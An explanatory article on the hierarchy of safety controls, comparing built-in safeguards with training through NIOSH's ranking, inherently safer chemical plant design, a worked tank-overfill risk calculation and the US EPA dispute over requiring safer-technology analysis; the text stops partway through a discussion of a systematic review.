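# The hierarchy of controls: why safety engineers prefer built-in safeguards to training

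## The ranking of safeguards and the reasons given for it

The hierarchy of controls is a ranked list of ways to protect people from a hazard. Employers, engineers and regulators use it to decide what to try first. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a toxic chemical, a moving blade or a height. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. A safeguard, also called a control in the safety literature, is any measure meant to prevent or limit that harm. The list ranks removing the hazard first and equipment that workers wear last, one step below rules and training.

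The best-known version of the hierarchy has five levels and comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The job of filling railway tank cars from above can illustrate all five. Workers have to climb onto the car to set up the feed hose, and they can fall.

Elimination means removing the hazard altogether. Jensen's solution for tank cars, in *Risk Reduction Strategies* (2007), is to replace them with cars that load from the bottom, so that nobody climbs them. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks elimination first because it makes exposure impossible.

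Substitution means replacing the hazard with a lesser one. NIOSH's example is replacing solvent-based printing ink with plant-based ink. Height fits this level awkwardly because a height can only be replaced with a smaller one, for example by using a car two metres tall instead of four.

An engineering control is a physical or technical change that separates people from a hazard or limits the harm it can do. Here it might be a fixed platform with guardrails beside the track.

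An administrative control is a rule, procedure, warning, schedule or training course, and it works by changing what people do. The employer could teach the crew to climb safely, forbid climbing in high wind, or limit who may go up.

Personal protective equipment, the last level, is what the worker wears, in this case a harness and a line. It protects only a worwho puts it on, fits it properly, clips it to something solid, and repeats these steps on the next car. Each step is a decision to use, a choice someone has to make before a safeguard protects anyone. The guardrail also depends on a decision, but the workplace makes that decision only once.

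The levels are less distinct than the usual pyramid diagram suggests. Jensen classifies safety nets under a bridge as a way of moderating the hazard, in the same group as substitution, while a reader of NIOSH's definitions would probably call them an engineering control. Some US standards treat warnings as a separate level, for a total of six. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, describes the NIOSH pyramid as one version of an idea that workplaces can adapt.

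### Where the order came from

The law required guards on machines long before anyone ranked safeguards. *What is a safety ‘control’?*, by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, traces the earliest legal mention of a control to the UK's Factory and Workshop Act of 1878, which made machine guarding compulsory in mills and factories. One of the earliest formal rankings appeared in 1955, in the third edition of the US National Safety Council's *Accident Prevention Manual*. It had three steps, none of which was training: eliminating the hazard from the machine, method, material or plant structure; if that was not feasible, guarding it or minimising it at its source; and if that also failed, protecting the operator with personal equipment.

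The theory came later, from road safety. Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies*, treated injury as a transfer of energy in amounts and at rates that the body cannot withstand. In a fall from height h, a worker of mass m loses potential energy mgh, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). For an 80-kilogram worker, this is about 3,100 joules at four metres and about 1,570 at two. Raheemy and colleagues cite research that associates energies above 1,500 joules with serious injury and death, so the shorter tank car halves the energy but leaves it slightly above that threshold.

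The rate at which energy reaches the body matters as much as the amount. A body that falls a height h and stops over a distance s undergoes an average deceleration of roughly h/s times gravity. A four-metre fall onto concrete, with five centimetres of give, averages about 80 times gravity, while the same fall into a net that gives by one metre averages about four. The article *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* cites two findings on how much a body can withstand. Hugh De Haven, the first to study injury quantitatively as an exchange of energy, documented people surviving falls of up to 150 feet. John Stapp, strapped in, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average deceleration of about 20 times gravity.

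Haddon's ten strategies follow the energy from its source to the injured person. Applied to the tank car, they run roughly like this:

1. Never create the hazard: load from the ground.
2. Reduce the amount of energy: use a lower car.
3. Prevent its release: put up a guardrail.
4. Slow or redirect the release: give the worker a line with a brake that lowers instead of dropping.
5. Separate people and energy in space or time: keep everyone out from under the work.
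6. Put a material barrier between them: build a canopy over the walkway below.
7. Modify the surface that people hit: pad it.
8. Strengthen whatever might suffer the damage, which offers little against a four-metre fall.
9. Detect the injury fast and stop it getting worse.
10. Repair and rehabilitate.

Haddon called his list a logical sequence, which is a weaker claim than calling it an order of effectiveness. Later writers drew on the list when they built their rankings, and nearly all of them put its first entry at the top. This list omits training too. When Jensen compared the published lists, he found nothing in Haddon's that corresponded to helping people perform safely.

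### The version for chemical plants

Chemical engineers arrived at a similar order by thinking about leaks. Inherently safer design means designing a plant so that the hazard is absent or small, instead of adding protection against it. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, credits Trevor Kletz of the British company ICI with first setting out the concept in 1978. Kletz's principle, "what you don't have, can't leak," applies to two major accidents. The first was the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, to which Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, dates the systematic study of the subject. The plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, because each pass through the reactor converted only a little of it and the rest had to go round again. The second was the 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, of methyl isocyanate, a chemical that plants of the time stored because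 it was convenient, though not essential.

Hendershot sorts safeguards into four categories and illustrates each with a lawn mower, whose hazard is the spinning blade.

- An inherent safeguard removes the hazard or shrinks it until the consequences are tolerable. A string trimmer has no blade. (Hendershot also suggests sheep.)
- A passive safeguard works without sensing anything or moving. The metal deck over the blade keeps hands and feet out simply by being there.
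- An active safeguard detects an unsafe condition and responds to it. A switch in the handle disengages the blade when the operator lets go.
- A procedural safeguard depends on people. Someone trains the operator to wear steel-toed shoes.

Elimination and substitution in the NIOSH version correspond to the chemical engineers' inherent category. Chemical engineers divide engineering controls into passive and active. They classify rules, training and protective equipment as procedural, so they do not rank training above or below protective equipment.

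The split between passive and active safeguards in the middle of the ranking is useful because it separates a wall from an alarm system. Kletz also distinguishes fire insulation from a material that does not burn. Insulation is passive, since nobody has to switch it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn avoids both problems.

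### The reasons for the order

Four reasons for the ranking recur in this literature or follow from its definitions. Each is a factual claim that could be false even if the others were true, so they are best considered separately. The case for the ranking depends heavily on them because, as Raheemy and colleagues point out, the ranking is based more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence.

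NIOSH's first reason for the ranking is that the upper levels of the hierarchy need little human action. Similarly, Jensen writes in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control* that administrative methods rank low because they ultimately depend on human performance, which engineers normally consider less reliable than equipment. If this is right, how well a harness protects a worker should vary with hurry, supervision and fit, while a guardrail's protection should hardly vary.

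The levels do not correspond perfectly to how much a safeguard depends on human action. Raheemy and colleagues describe a newer classification built around the "direct control", a safeguard against high-energy hazards that still works when a person makes an unrelated mistake, provided someone has installed, checked and used it properly. Machine guards, seat belts and systems that limit the distance of a free fall all qualify, so a harness from the bottom of the NIOSH ranking can share a class with a guard from the middle. The harness still protects a worker who stumbles, but only if the worker has clipped it on.

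The upper levels are also supposed to stay in place once installed, while administrative controls and protective equipment take, in NIOSH's words, "significant and ongoing effort" from workers and supervisors. The claim is strongest for elimination. Jensen's 2007 article allows that it can be a permanent and completely reliable fix, though some versions remove the hazard only nearly all of the time. The claim is weaker for added equipment, as Kletz's insulation example shows. NIOSH says that a good engineering control should prevent users from tampering with it and should not make the work harder, conditions that would be unnecessary if guards always stayed in place.

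Built-in safeguards can also protect more people. A guardrail protects everyone on the platform, including untrained visitors, while a harness protects only its wearer. NIOSH does not list this as a separate reason, but it does note that engineering controls save the most money when they protect several workers.

That remark belongs to the argument from cost. NIOSH grants that engineering controls can cost more at the start, but holds that they tend to cost less to run. The condition for this is simple to write down. Suppose a platform costs K to build and m a year to maintain, and that harnesses, with their training and inspection, cost c a year for each of n workers. The platform is the cheaper choice after T years if

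K + mT < ncT, or T > K / (nc − m).

Suppose K is $20,000, m is $500 and c is $450. The platform then pays for itself after five years with ten workers, but takes fifty years with two. If nc is smaller than m, it never pays for itself. The claim about cost therefore holds only when the crew is large enough and the work continues for long enough. It is probably false for a single repair on a roof that nobody will visit again.

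The cost also depends on timing. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution can be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is being designed, and the hardest to introduce once it is running. A railway can specify bottom loading when it orders new tank cars, but switching would cost more if it already owned a thousand of the other kind. This is the reasoning behind Prevention through Design, NIOSH's national initiative to get safety considered whenever anyone designs tools, buildings, equipment or work processes that affect workers. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* cites a voluntary US standard, Z590.3, which likewise recommends avoiding hazards at the outset over removing them later.

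Companies may not adopt a safer design even when it saves money. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating machine that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment and held a much smaller amount of hazardous liquid. Very few companies bought it, because distillation equipment was a small part of a project's total cost and managers did not want to risk a delay to save a small percentage.

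### An order of consideration

Under the standards, engineers may need safeguards from several levels of the ranking, even after choosing the highest one available. *Hierarchies of Control*, a textbook chapter on two of these standards, describes steps that decision makers consider in sequence until the remaining risk is acceptable. Jensen stresses that choosing one strategy does not rule out the others, and gives the example of a room containing some flammable vapour. Ventilation keeps the concentration low, rules keep out sparks, monitors raise the alarm if the concentration climbs, and an automatic system puts out any fire.

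Lower levels also give workers interim protection. NIOSH expects employers to provide protective equipment while they develop better controls, and wherever other controls cannot reduce exposure to a safe level.

Another reason for combining levels is that a design is safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Hendershot gives the example of a plant that replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with high-pressure carbon dioxide. The change removes the fire hazard but creates a pressure hazard, which needs its own safeguards. Hendershot therefore says that the order of reliability holds "usually (but not always)", and that real systems need most or all of the four categories at once.

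### Where training sits

NIOSH lists training under administrative controls, the fourth of its five levels, and Hendershot lists it under procedural safeguards, the last of four. Some bodies go further. Raheemy and colleagues report that the International Council on Mining and Metals excludes management plans and behaviour-based safety tools from its definition of a control. The UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors considers training too unreliable to be a main protective measure and treats it as a support for those measures.

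Training ranks low because it relies on people acting correctly every time and does not reduce the hazard itself. Hendershot describes a chemical reaction that could, at worst, run away and reach 120 pounds per square inch, inside a vessel built to hold 200. The vessel contains the pressure whatever the people nearby are doing. Hendershot's example of a procedural safeguard is an operator trained to shut off the feeds and cool the reactor if the temperature passes 75°C. That operator has to notice the reading, remember the instruction and act in time, on every shift.

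Training is still necessary. NIOSH tells employers to train workers and supervisors to use whatever controls the employer chooses, at any level of the hierarchy. The low rank applies to training as the main protection against a hazard, so a company can accept the ranking and still train its workers extensively.

Hendershot and Jensen rank the design of controls and displays differently. Hendershot once worked in a plant where the arrangement of the control room and the equipment made mistakes more likely. Hendershot classes correcting such a layout as simplification, one of the four routes to inherently safer design, and so places it at the top of the hierarchy. Jensen puts the design of controls and displays in the same strategy as training, in the lowest of three priority groups, because both help people to perform safely. The reasons given for the hierarchy support Hendershot's ranking,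 since a clear layout helps every operator on every shift, including those who missed the training.

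## Choosing safeguards for one hazard, with numbers

An imaginary tank at a chemical plant holds up to 50 cubic metres of a toxic liquid, which a pump supplies from the production unit next door. If the pump keeps running after the tank is full, liquid pours out of the vent, spreads across the ground and evaporates, and the wind carries the vapour towards the control room and the nearest houses. To make the tank safer, an engineer would normally describe the hazard, list options from the top of the ranking down, sort them, estimate how often each would fail, check which ones the plant can build and afford, and write down why the higher-ranked ones were rejected.

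The liquid can escape if someone overfills the tank or if the tank splits, and a change that helps with one can make the other worse. Suppose the plant replaces its 50-cubic-metre tank with one that holds 5. If the smaller tank splits, a tenth as much escapes. But the plant has to fill it ten times as often, and each time someone could leave the pump running. The amount spilled in an overfill depends on how fast the pump runs and how soon somebody notices, and hardly at all on the size of the tank. So the smaller tank reduces the danger from a split but probably increases the danger from overfilling. An engineer who described the hazard only as "toxic liquid" could easily miss this.

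### Options from the top

Chemical engineers have four standard prompts for the top of the hierarchy: substitute, minimise, moderate and simplify. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) takes them from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The study concerned a plant at Institute, West Virginia, that made pesticides using methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal. Its committee had to compare its own analysis of the plant's processes with earlier assessments by Bayer and previous owners. The four prompts suit methyl isocyanate well because it is an intermediate, which a pesticide plant makes only to turn into something else.

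To substitute, a pesticide maker would look for a way to make the same product without methyl isocyanate. The owner of the imaginary tank would look for a less toxic liquid that does the same job.

Minimising means keeping as little of the material as the process allows. Kletz pointed out that storing methyl isocyanate at Bhopal was convenient but not essential. A plant that uses the chemical as fast as it makes it can leak only what is in some of its pipes and reactors. The tank in this example could likewise be removed by piping the liquid straight to the next reactor, but a fault in that reactor would then stop the production unit as well.

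Moderating keeps the material but reduces the danger by diluting it, chilling it, or moving it further from people. A cold spill evaporates more slowly, which gives people downwind more time. Simplifying removes complexity that leads to mistakes. The tank might have one feed line with one valve instead of three lines, any of which someone could leave open.

A smaller stock also limits the worst case, which the National Research Council counts as a particular advantage of inherently safer design. If every release loses the whole stock, cutting the stock to a tenth reduces the average loss by as much as adding a safeguard that stops nine releases in ten. But when the safeguard fails, all 50 cubic metres can still escape, whereas a plant that holds 5 can never lose more than 5.

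A plant can also lower its own risk by passing it to someone else. If the owner scraps the tank and brings in the liquid by road every morning, people near the fence are safer, but at the expense of people along the road. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a definition of inherently safer technology in 2010. Under that definition, which the National Research Council summarises, decision makers should look for such transfers of risk from one population to another.

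Customers are one reason why these options get harder once a plant is running. Before a product goes on sale, nobody has evaluated samples of it or made commitments that depend on its particular characteristics. Afterwards, a new reaction route needs laboratory work, a pilot plant and buyers who will accept what comes out of it. An existing plant will therefore often end up further down the list, with safeguards that leave the tank where it is:

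- a dike, meaning a wall around the tank that holds a spill;
- an overflow pipe that drains into an empty catch tank;
- an automatic trip, in which a sensor shuts the feed valve when the level gets too high;
- an alarm that a trained operator answers by shutting the valve;
- a rule against filling the tank beyond 80 per cent.

### Sorting them by what happens when someone slips

Engineers can first sort the options into the four categories used in chemical engineering (inherent, passive, active and procedural). A more useful way to sort them is by what each would do after a particular mistake, such as an operator starting the pump and forgetting about it.

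| Option | Usual category | If the operator forgets the pump | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tank | Inherent | Nothing can overfill | Stop anyone from adding a tank later |
| Chilled liquid | Inherent | The spill happens but evaporates more slowly | Keep the chiller running |
| Dike | Passive | The wall holds the liquid; vapour still rises | Keep the wall sound and its drain shut |
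| Overflow pipe and catch tank | Passive | The liquid drains away until the catch tank is full | Keep the catch tank empty |
| Automatic trip | Active | The valve shuts, if sensor and valve work | Test and repair both |
| Alarm and trained operator | Procedural | The valve shuts, if the operator reacts in time | Notice, decide and act, every time |
| 80 per cent rule | Procedural | The tank overfills, only a little later | Follow the rule at every filling |

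The third column is close to the idea of a direct control, which Raheemy and colleagues consider a promising way to define and judge safeguards. A direct control must target the high-energy hazard, work when people have installed, checked and used it properly, and still work if someone makes an unrelated mistake. These criteria don't fit a toxic liquid perfectly, but they still distinguish the options well. The automatic trip meets all three. The alarm fails the third, because a distracted operator is both the likely cause of the overfill and the person who has to answer the alarm. The dike still works after any mistake at the pump, but it deals with only part of the hazard because vapour passes over it.

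Engineers disagree about which category some safeguards belong in. The National Research Council describes a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, which some engineers call inherently safer and others call passive, because the high pressure still arises and only the steel holds it in. Refrigeration is also hard to classify. The Council's study lists it as a form of moderating, and therefore as inherent, but also quotes a definition that requires an inherently safer process to reduce the hazard in a way that is "permanent and inseparable". A chiller doesn't clearly meet that definition, because it needs electricity and anyone can switch it off.

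Alarms have the same trouble. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists them among active measures in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule on chemical accidents. An alarm by itself stops nothing, though, and the operator who has to respond belongs to the procedural category. Raheemy and colleagues found several schemes for classifying safeguards and no validated one. For the purpose of choosing, then, the label matters less than what the safeguard does when someone slips and what work it leaves for people. (For the purpose of satisfying a regulator the label can matter a great deal.)

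### Multiplying the layers

Sorting puts the trip above the operator, but it does not tell the engineer how much better the trip is, or whether the tank needs both. Layer of protection analysis puts numbers on the choice. It starts from how often the dangerous event begins, and multiplies by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard does not work when someone needs it:

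releases per year = overfills per year × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose the pump runs on past the full mark once in 10 years, or 0.1 times a year, the trained operator fails to respond to the alarm in time one time in 10, and the trip fails one time in 100. These are round numbers for illustration. A real analysis would need figures from the plant's own records or from similar equipment.

- With the operator alone: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 releases a year, or one in 100 years.
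- With the trip alone: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 releases a year, or one in 1,000 years.
- With both, if they fail independently: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 releases a year, or one in 10,000 years.

The trip comes out ten times better because the engineer entered a failure probability ten times smaller, so the calculation does not show that machines are more reliable than people. If that probability is wrong, the conclusion is wrong too.

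The multiplication does show how much a safeguard's value depends on the safeguards already in place. On a bare tank, the trained operator cuts releases from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, which avoids 0.09. On a tank that already has a working trip, the same operator cuts them from 0.001 to 0.0001, which avoids 0.0009. If a release costs $10 million, the alarm and the training are worth $900,000 a year on the first tank and $9,000 a year on the second. A plant could reasonably pay for the training course on the bare tank and spend the money elsewhere once the trip is installed.

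The options at the top of the list change a different part of the calculation. Removing the tank reduces the number of overfills to zero, so no further multiplication is needed. Chilling the liquid or moving the tank makes each release less harmful but does not change how often overfills happen. An engineer who compares options only by frequency will therefore undervalue these two.

### Two safeguards that share a sensor

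The figure of one release in 10,000 years is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. Their failure probabilities can be multiplied only when the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail.

Suppose the plant uses one level sensor for both the alarm and the trip to save money, and that the sensor accounts for nearly all of the trip's failures. It fails one time in 100. When it fails, the valve stays open and the alarm stays silent, so the operator's training doesn't help because the operator gets no signal to act. The two safeguards together now fail one time in 100, and the tank has 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 releases a year. That is ten times the rate with independent safeguards and the same as the rate with the trip alone.

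More generally, if some shared cause disables both safeguards with probability c, their combined probability of failure is

p = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂.

If the operator fails with probability 0.1 and the trip with probability 0.01, the product p₁ × p₂ is 0.001. A shared cause that disables both safeguards one time in 1,000 is therefore enough to double the number of releases. To claim the 0.001 figure, the engineer has to show that all the shared causes together are much rarer than that. A second sensor helps, but less than it appears to if both sensors share a power supply, come from the same faulty batch, or were set by one technician from the same wrong data sheet.

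The risk is higher still when a failure of the shared part also causes the overfill. Perhaps half of the overfills begin because the sensor sticks and shows room in a full tank, so the operator keeps filling. Both safeguards have then already failed in 0.05 overfills a year, and the tank releases liquid about once in 20 years, 500 times the rate calculated for independent safeguards. The individual safeguards are unchanged, and each might still pass its own inspection.

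### The people behind the automatic trip

The table lists the trip as a safeguard that works without the operator, but it still depends on technicians to test it. Years can pass without an overfill, and if the trip's sensor or valve fails in that time, nobody knows until a test reveals the fault or the tank overflows.

Call the rate at which hidden faults arise λ (per year), and the time between tests T (in years). Right after a test the trip works. After a time t, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. An overfill can come at any moment between tests, so the relevant figure is the average of λt from 0 to T:

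probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

Suppose faults arise at 0.1 a year, one in ten years. The owner's testing schedule then decides how good the trip is.

| Time between tests | Trip's probability of failure | Releases per year with the trip alone |
|---|---|---|
| About ten weeks | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Six months | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| One year | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Two years | 0.1 | 0.01 |

This trip needs a test about every ten weeks to achieve the 0.01 probability of failure used in the earlier calculation. With a test every two years, the probability is about 0.1 (0.094 by the exact formula), no better than the operator's. These figures assume that each test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate. If a technician leaves the valve isolated after one test in 50, the probability of failure rises by about 0.02, however often the tests take place.

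So the built-in safeguard still depends on someone's decision, but that person is now a maintenance planner scheduling tests rather than an operator with a few minutes to respond to an overfill. The formula doesn't show why this is still an improvement. A planner who misses a test can catch up the following week, and the trip will probably be working in the meantime, whereas an operator who misses the alarm gets no second chance. A manager can also check a list of overdue tests, but nobody can check in advance whether an operator will be paying attention on a particular night. These advantages exist only if the plant does the tests. If the owner installs a trip and cuts the maintenance budget, the trip may protect the plant no better than the training course, even though it costs more.

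The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to the dike, because its wall can crack and someone can leave its drain open. It hardly applies to the option of having no tank.

### What the plant can build, and what it should write down

A safer option can be in use elsewhere and still be very hard to adopt. Some oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride for alkylation, a step in making petrol. EPA describes the chemical as lethal at 30 parts per million. Other refineries use sulfuric acid, ionic liquids or solid catalysts instead. EPA found estimates ranging from $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a hydrogen fluoride unit.

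For the tank, the feasibility check might rule out three options. The plant can't remove the tank because the next reactor stops several times a month, and without the tank each stop would shut down the production unit. It can't switch to a less toxic liquid because none gives an acceptable product. A smaller tank would need filling more often. Chilling is feasible but would cost more than the harm it prevents. The plant settles on a dike, a trip that has its own sensor and is tested every ten weeks, and an alarm on a separate sensor to alert the operator.

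A useful record of this decision gives a reason for each rejection that someone can check later. Writing "the reactor stops several times a month" instead of "not practicable" lets a later engineer reconsider the option of having no tank if a better reactor becomes available. The record should also list the assumptions behind the numbers, especially the separate sensors and the testing schedule, since a later owner is most likely to change those without realising that the whole calculation depends on them.

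Without a requirement, a company might do this well, badly or not at all. The EPA has gone back and forth for about a decade on whether to require it.

### The American dispute over a duty to look

EPA's Risk Management Program covers more than 11,000 facilities that hold dangerous chemicals above certain quantities. In 2017 the agency told paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer technologies and document whether the inherently safer ones were practicable. It withdrew the requirement in 2019 and brought back a stronger version in 2024. That version had three parts, as EPA describes it:

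- Petroleum and chemical manufacturers with processes in the strictest of the program's three levels had to evaluate safer alternatives.
- Some of them also had to assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable. This group consisted of plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries with hydrogen fluoride alkylation, and plants that had had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.
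- The same group had to put in at least one practicable passive measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that protected people equally well.

Here the labels have legal force. The owner of the imaginary tank could satisfy the third part with a dike. An owner who preferred a trip and a trained operator would have to show that together they were as effective as a passive measure. The rule was milder than the ranking it came from, because it did not require anyone to adopt an inherently safer design.

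A coalition of industry groups, including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, asked the agency to reconsider. EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* records that the agency refused in December 2024 and then, under a new administration, announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider. The proposal, released on 24 February 2026, would rescind the duties to assess practicability and to implement a measure, and it would end the evaluation for existing processes. New processes in the strictest level, in any industry, would still need an evaluation. Their owners would have to consider inherently safer designs, then passive, active and procedural measures, in that order. Both administrations thus accept the ranking but disagree about whether the owners of existing plants should have to apply it.

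Cost is the agency's most concrete reason. Accidents at the plants that would have had to implement a measure cost an average of $277.57 million a year between 2014 and 2023. EPA estimates that the implementation duty would cost $168.7 million a year, so it would have to prevent at least 60 per cent of those losses to pay for itself. Including the evaluations and assessments that have to come first raises the cost to $208.9 million and the threshold to 75 per cent. The agency knows of no data that suggest a reduction of even half.

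This is the same calculation as the one for the operator's training, on a national scale, and it has two weaknesses. The agency acknowledges that its figure for accident losses leaves out some kinds of damage. A ten-year average can also leave out accidents like Bhopal, which do not happen in most decades, and preventing them is the strongest reason to keep less of a toxic chemical on site. Still, 60 per cent is a high threshold, and supporters of the rule have not produced evidence that the rule would meet it.

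EPA also argues that plants are already getting safer. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, while the number of registered facilities fell only from 12,396 to 11,510. The American Chemistry Council told a public hearing in March 2026 that its members' unplanned releases had dropped 22 per cent since 2017, according to The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*. These declines came before the 2024 duties applied to anyone, so something else must have caused them. They do not show whether the new duties would have reduced accidents further.

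The agency's inference from clean records is weaker, because such records are decent evidence about frequent small accidents but almost none about rare large ones. At least 72 per cent of the plants in the group had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023, and EPA concludes that the duty would burden them without any tangible benefit. With only the operator, the tank has 0.01 releases a year and about a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. Adding an independent trip raises that chance to about 99.95 per cent. The tank is 100 times as dangerous without the trip, but either version will very probably have a clean record after five years.

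The figures for refineries that use hydrogen fluoride can be misread in the same way. Six of the 43 accounted for 89 per cent of the group's accident costs from 2014 to 2023. The agency takes this as a sign that most of the others manage the risk effectively, and it may be right. But if costs come mainly from a few rare and very large accidents, a handful of refineries would account for most of the total even if all 43 were equally dangerous.

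The plants that the 2024 rule singled out have accidents more often than other registered facilities. They made up 662 of the 11,510 facilities, or about 6 per cent, but had 91 of the 335 accidents with offsite effects, or 27 per cent. Their accident rate was about six times that of the other facilities. EPA emphasizes that most of these accidents happened elsewhere, which is true but doesn't change the difference in rates. However, the comparison also makes the 2024 rule look better than it should, because some plants were in the group because they had already had an accident.

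There is little direct evidence on whether such a duty works, and the agency has drawn different conclusions from it. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California already require companies to consider inherently safer processes. In 2019 the agency found that places with such rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole, and treated this as a reason to withdraw the federal requirement. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. It relied instead on case studies, its technical judgement, and the views of researchers and the federal board that investigates chemical accidents. In its 2026 proposal, the agency again calls the data limited and treats the lack of proof as a reason not to impose the cost.

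The 2022 reading seems right, because counts that small are consistent with a large benefit or none. The remaining disagreement is about who should have to prove their case. The proposal would at least gather some evidence, because owners of new processes would report which kinds of safer design they considered, which they adopted, and whether cost or technical difficulty ruled out the others.

Two further objections in the proposal are about engineering. Changing an existing process can introduce hazards that nobody recognised during the evaluation, and layers of ordinary safeguards may protect people as well as some inherently safer technologies do. Both are true of some plants, as the tank example shows, and they are good reasons not to require one design everywhere. They are weaker objections to requiring owners to evaluate the options, because an evaluation gives an owner the best chance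 of finding such problems. EPA replies that assessing practicability without implementing anything is paperwork with no safety benefit, and that owners are in the best position to decide. Owners do know their plants best, but they do not bear all of the harm when a toxic cloud crosses the fence, so their calculation can differ from one that includes the neighbours.

Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, said the proposal would correct "an egregious overreach" (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Drummond praises EPA proposal to roll back Biden-era rule*). The New Lede reports that opponents point to the estimated 177 million Americans who live where an accident at one of these plants could reach them. Opponents also cite a count by the legal group Earthjustice of 90 deaths and more than 19,000 injuries between 2004 and 2020. The 177 million figure does not measure how likely an accident is. The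 deaths and injuries are better evidence of harm, though they do not show how much of it an analysis of safer technologies would have prevented.

The agency extended the comment period to 11 May 2026, and news coverage up to early October 2026 reports no final rule. The regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website still lists the rule at the proposal stage. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) says EPA expects to publish a final version in late 2026. Until it does, the 2024 duties remain law, and existing plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply.

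## What comparisons across many workplaces show

The trip on the imaginary tank outperformed the trained operator only because the engineer assigned it a smaller failure probability. Finding out whether built-in safeguards outperform training in real workplaces requires data. NIOSH describes its order of preference as "based on general effectiveness", which suggests that someone has measured it. But Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the ranking, wrote in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research", as quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*.

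### An order that nobody derived from data

Barnett repeated the charge in a 1986 paper with Brickman and again in 2020, after reviewing 66 publications that had appeared since 1952. According to Raheemy and colleagues, he found 21 different versions of the hierarchy and concluded that each one, including the order of its levels, came from consensus or speculation. Jensen's explanation is that writers first sorted the ways of reducing risk into categories and then assumed that the categories ran from most to least effective.

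Barnett seems right that the ranking began as professional opinion, but it can still be correct. Barnett also argued that counterexamples disprove its general validity. Cars and aircraft have hundreds of hazards that nobody can eliminate or guard against, and if each had its own warning, there would be too many for any to work. These examples show that the ranking gives little help with a complicated machine, but not that a warning ever protects people better than a guard would.

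Experienced engineers have seen many accidents, so their agreement is some evidence, but their experience seldom includes a fair comparison. An article in In Compliance Magazine describes the green transformer boxes that stand in American backyards and parking lots. In the 1970s, several small children crawled into boxes that someone had left unlocked. Manufacturers could not remove the high voltage, so they made the boxes harder to enter and added a warning label, "Mr. Ouch", designed and tested to scare children away. The article reports no known injury to a child from a labelled box since the early 1980s and argues that the label mostly worked. That may be true, but without similar boxes that were equally hard to enter and had no label, nobody can tell which change protected the children.

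A comparison also needs agreement about what belongs in each level, but Raheemy and colleagues found no agreed definition even of a safety control. Writers use "barrier", "defence" and "safeguard" for the same thing, or for different things, often without explaining the choice. A permit-to-work, a document that authorises a crew to start a dangerous job, is an administrative "paper barrier" in one scheme, a lower-tier safeguard in another and a soft defence in a third. Schemes built around critical controls leave it out. Two researchers who sorted the same studies by different schemes could therefore get different averages for administrative controls, even if they agreed about every result.

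Raheemy and colleagues suggest a shared definition of a control based on four features that recur in the literature. A control is chosen for a specific hazard, acts directly on the hazardous energy, can pass or fail an inspection, and still works when someone makes a mistake. This definition would make discussion clearer but the ranking harder to test. Training fails at least two of the four conditions, so it would no longer count as a control, and the claim that controls protect better than training would become partly a matter of definition.

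Their conclusion that the ranking lacks a solid empirical basis also depends on their search, which was limited to papers about controls that also mentioned accident models or safety management. A trial of a new machine guard might use none of those terms, and they acknowledge that they may have missed work on equivalent measures under other names. They call for research that compares the levels directly, though a large review published four years earlier had already made part of that comparison.

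### A hundred studies

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration, compares broad types of safety measure across all industries. The reviewers found 60,460 references. They removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and set aside 94 studies that followed a single group without enough other information, which left 100 studies to analyse. Some studies tested more than one measure, so the review covers 120 interventions, meaning anything an employer or a government deliberately does to make accidents rarer or less severe.

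The 94 studies were weak evidence because workplaces often act after a bad year. Suppose a factory averages 10 injuries a year, has 16 in one unlucky year, and responds with a safety course. If the next year is average, injuries fall by 38 per cent even if nobody learned anything.

The 100 remaining studies deal with this problem in different ways, some of them better than others:

- Sixteen were randomised trials, in which chance decided which groups of workers got the new measure.
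- Thirty compared a group that got the measure with one that did not, before and after, without randomising them.
- Fifty-four took repeated measurements over time, at least one of them before the change. Of these, 24 followed one group and had no comparison.

Dyreborg and colleagues rated about a third of the studies as high quality, a quarter as moderate and the rest as low. The reliance on repeated measurements is partly unavoidable because a new law usually covers everyone at once, leaving no control group.

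The classes they used differ from the five levels of the NIOSH hierarchy. They sorted interventions by what each was meant to change:

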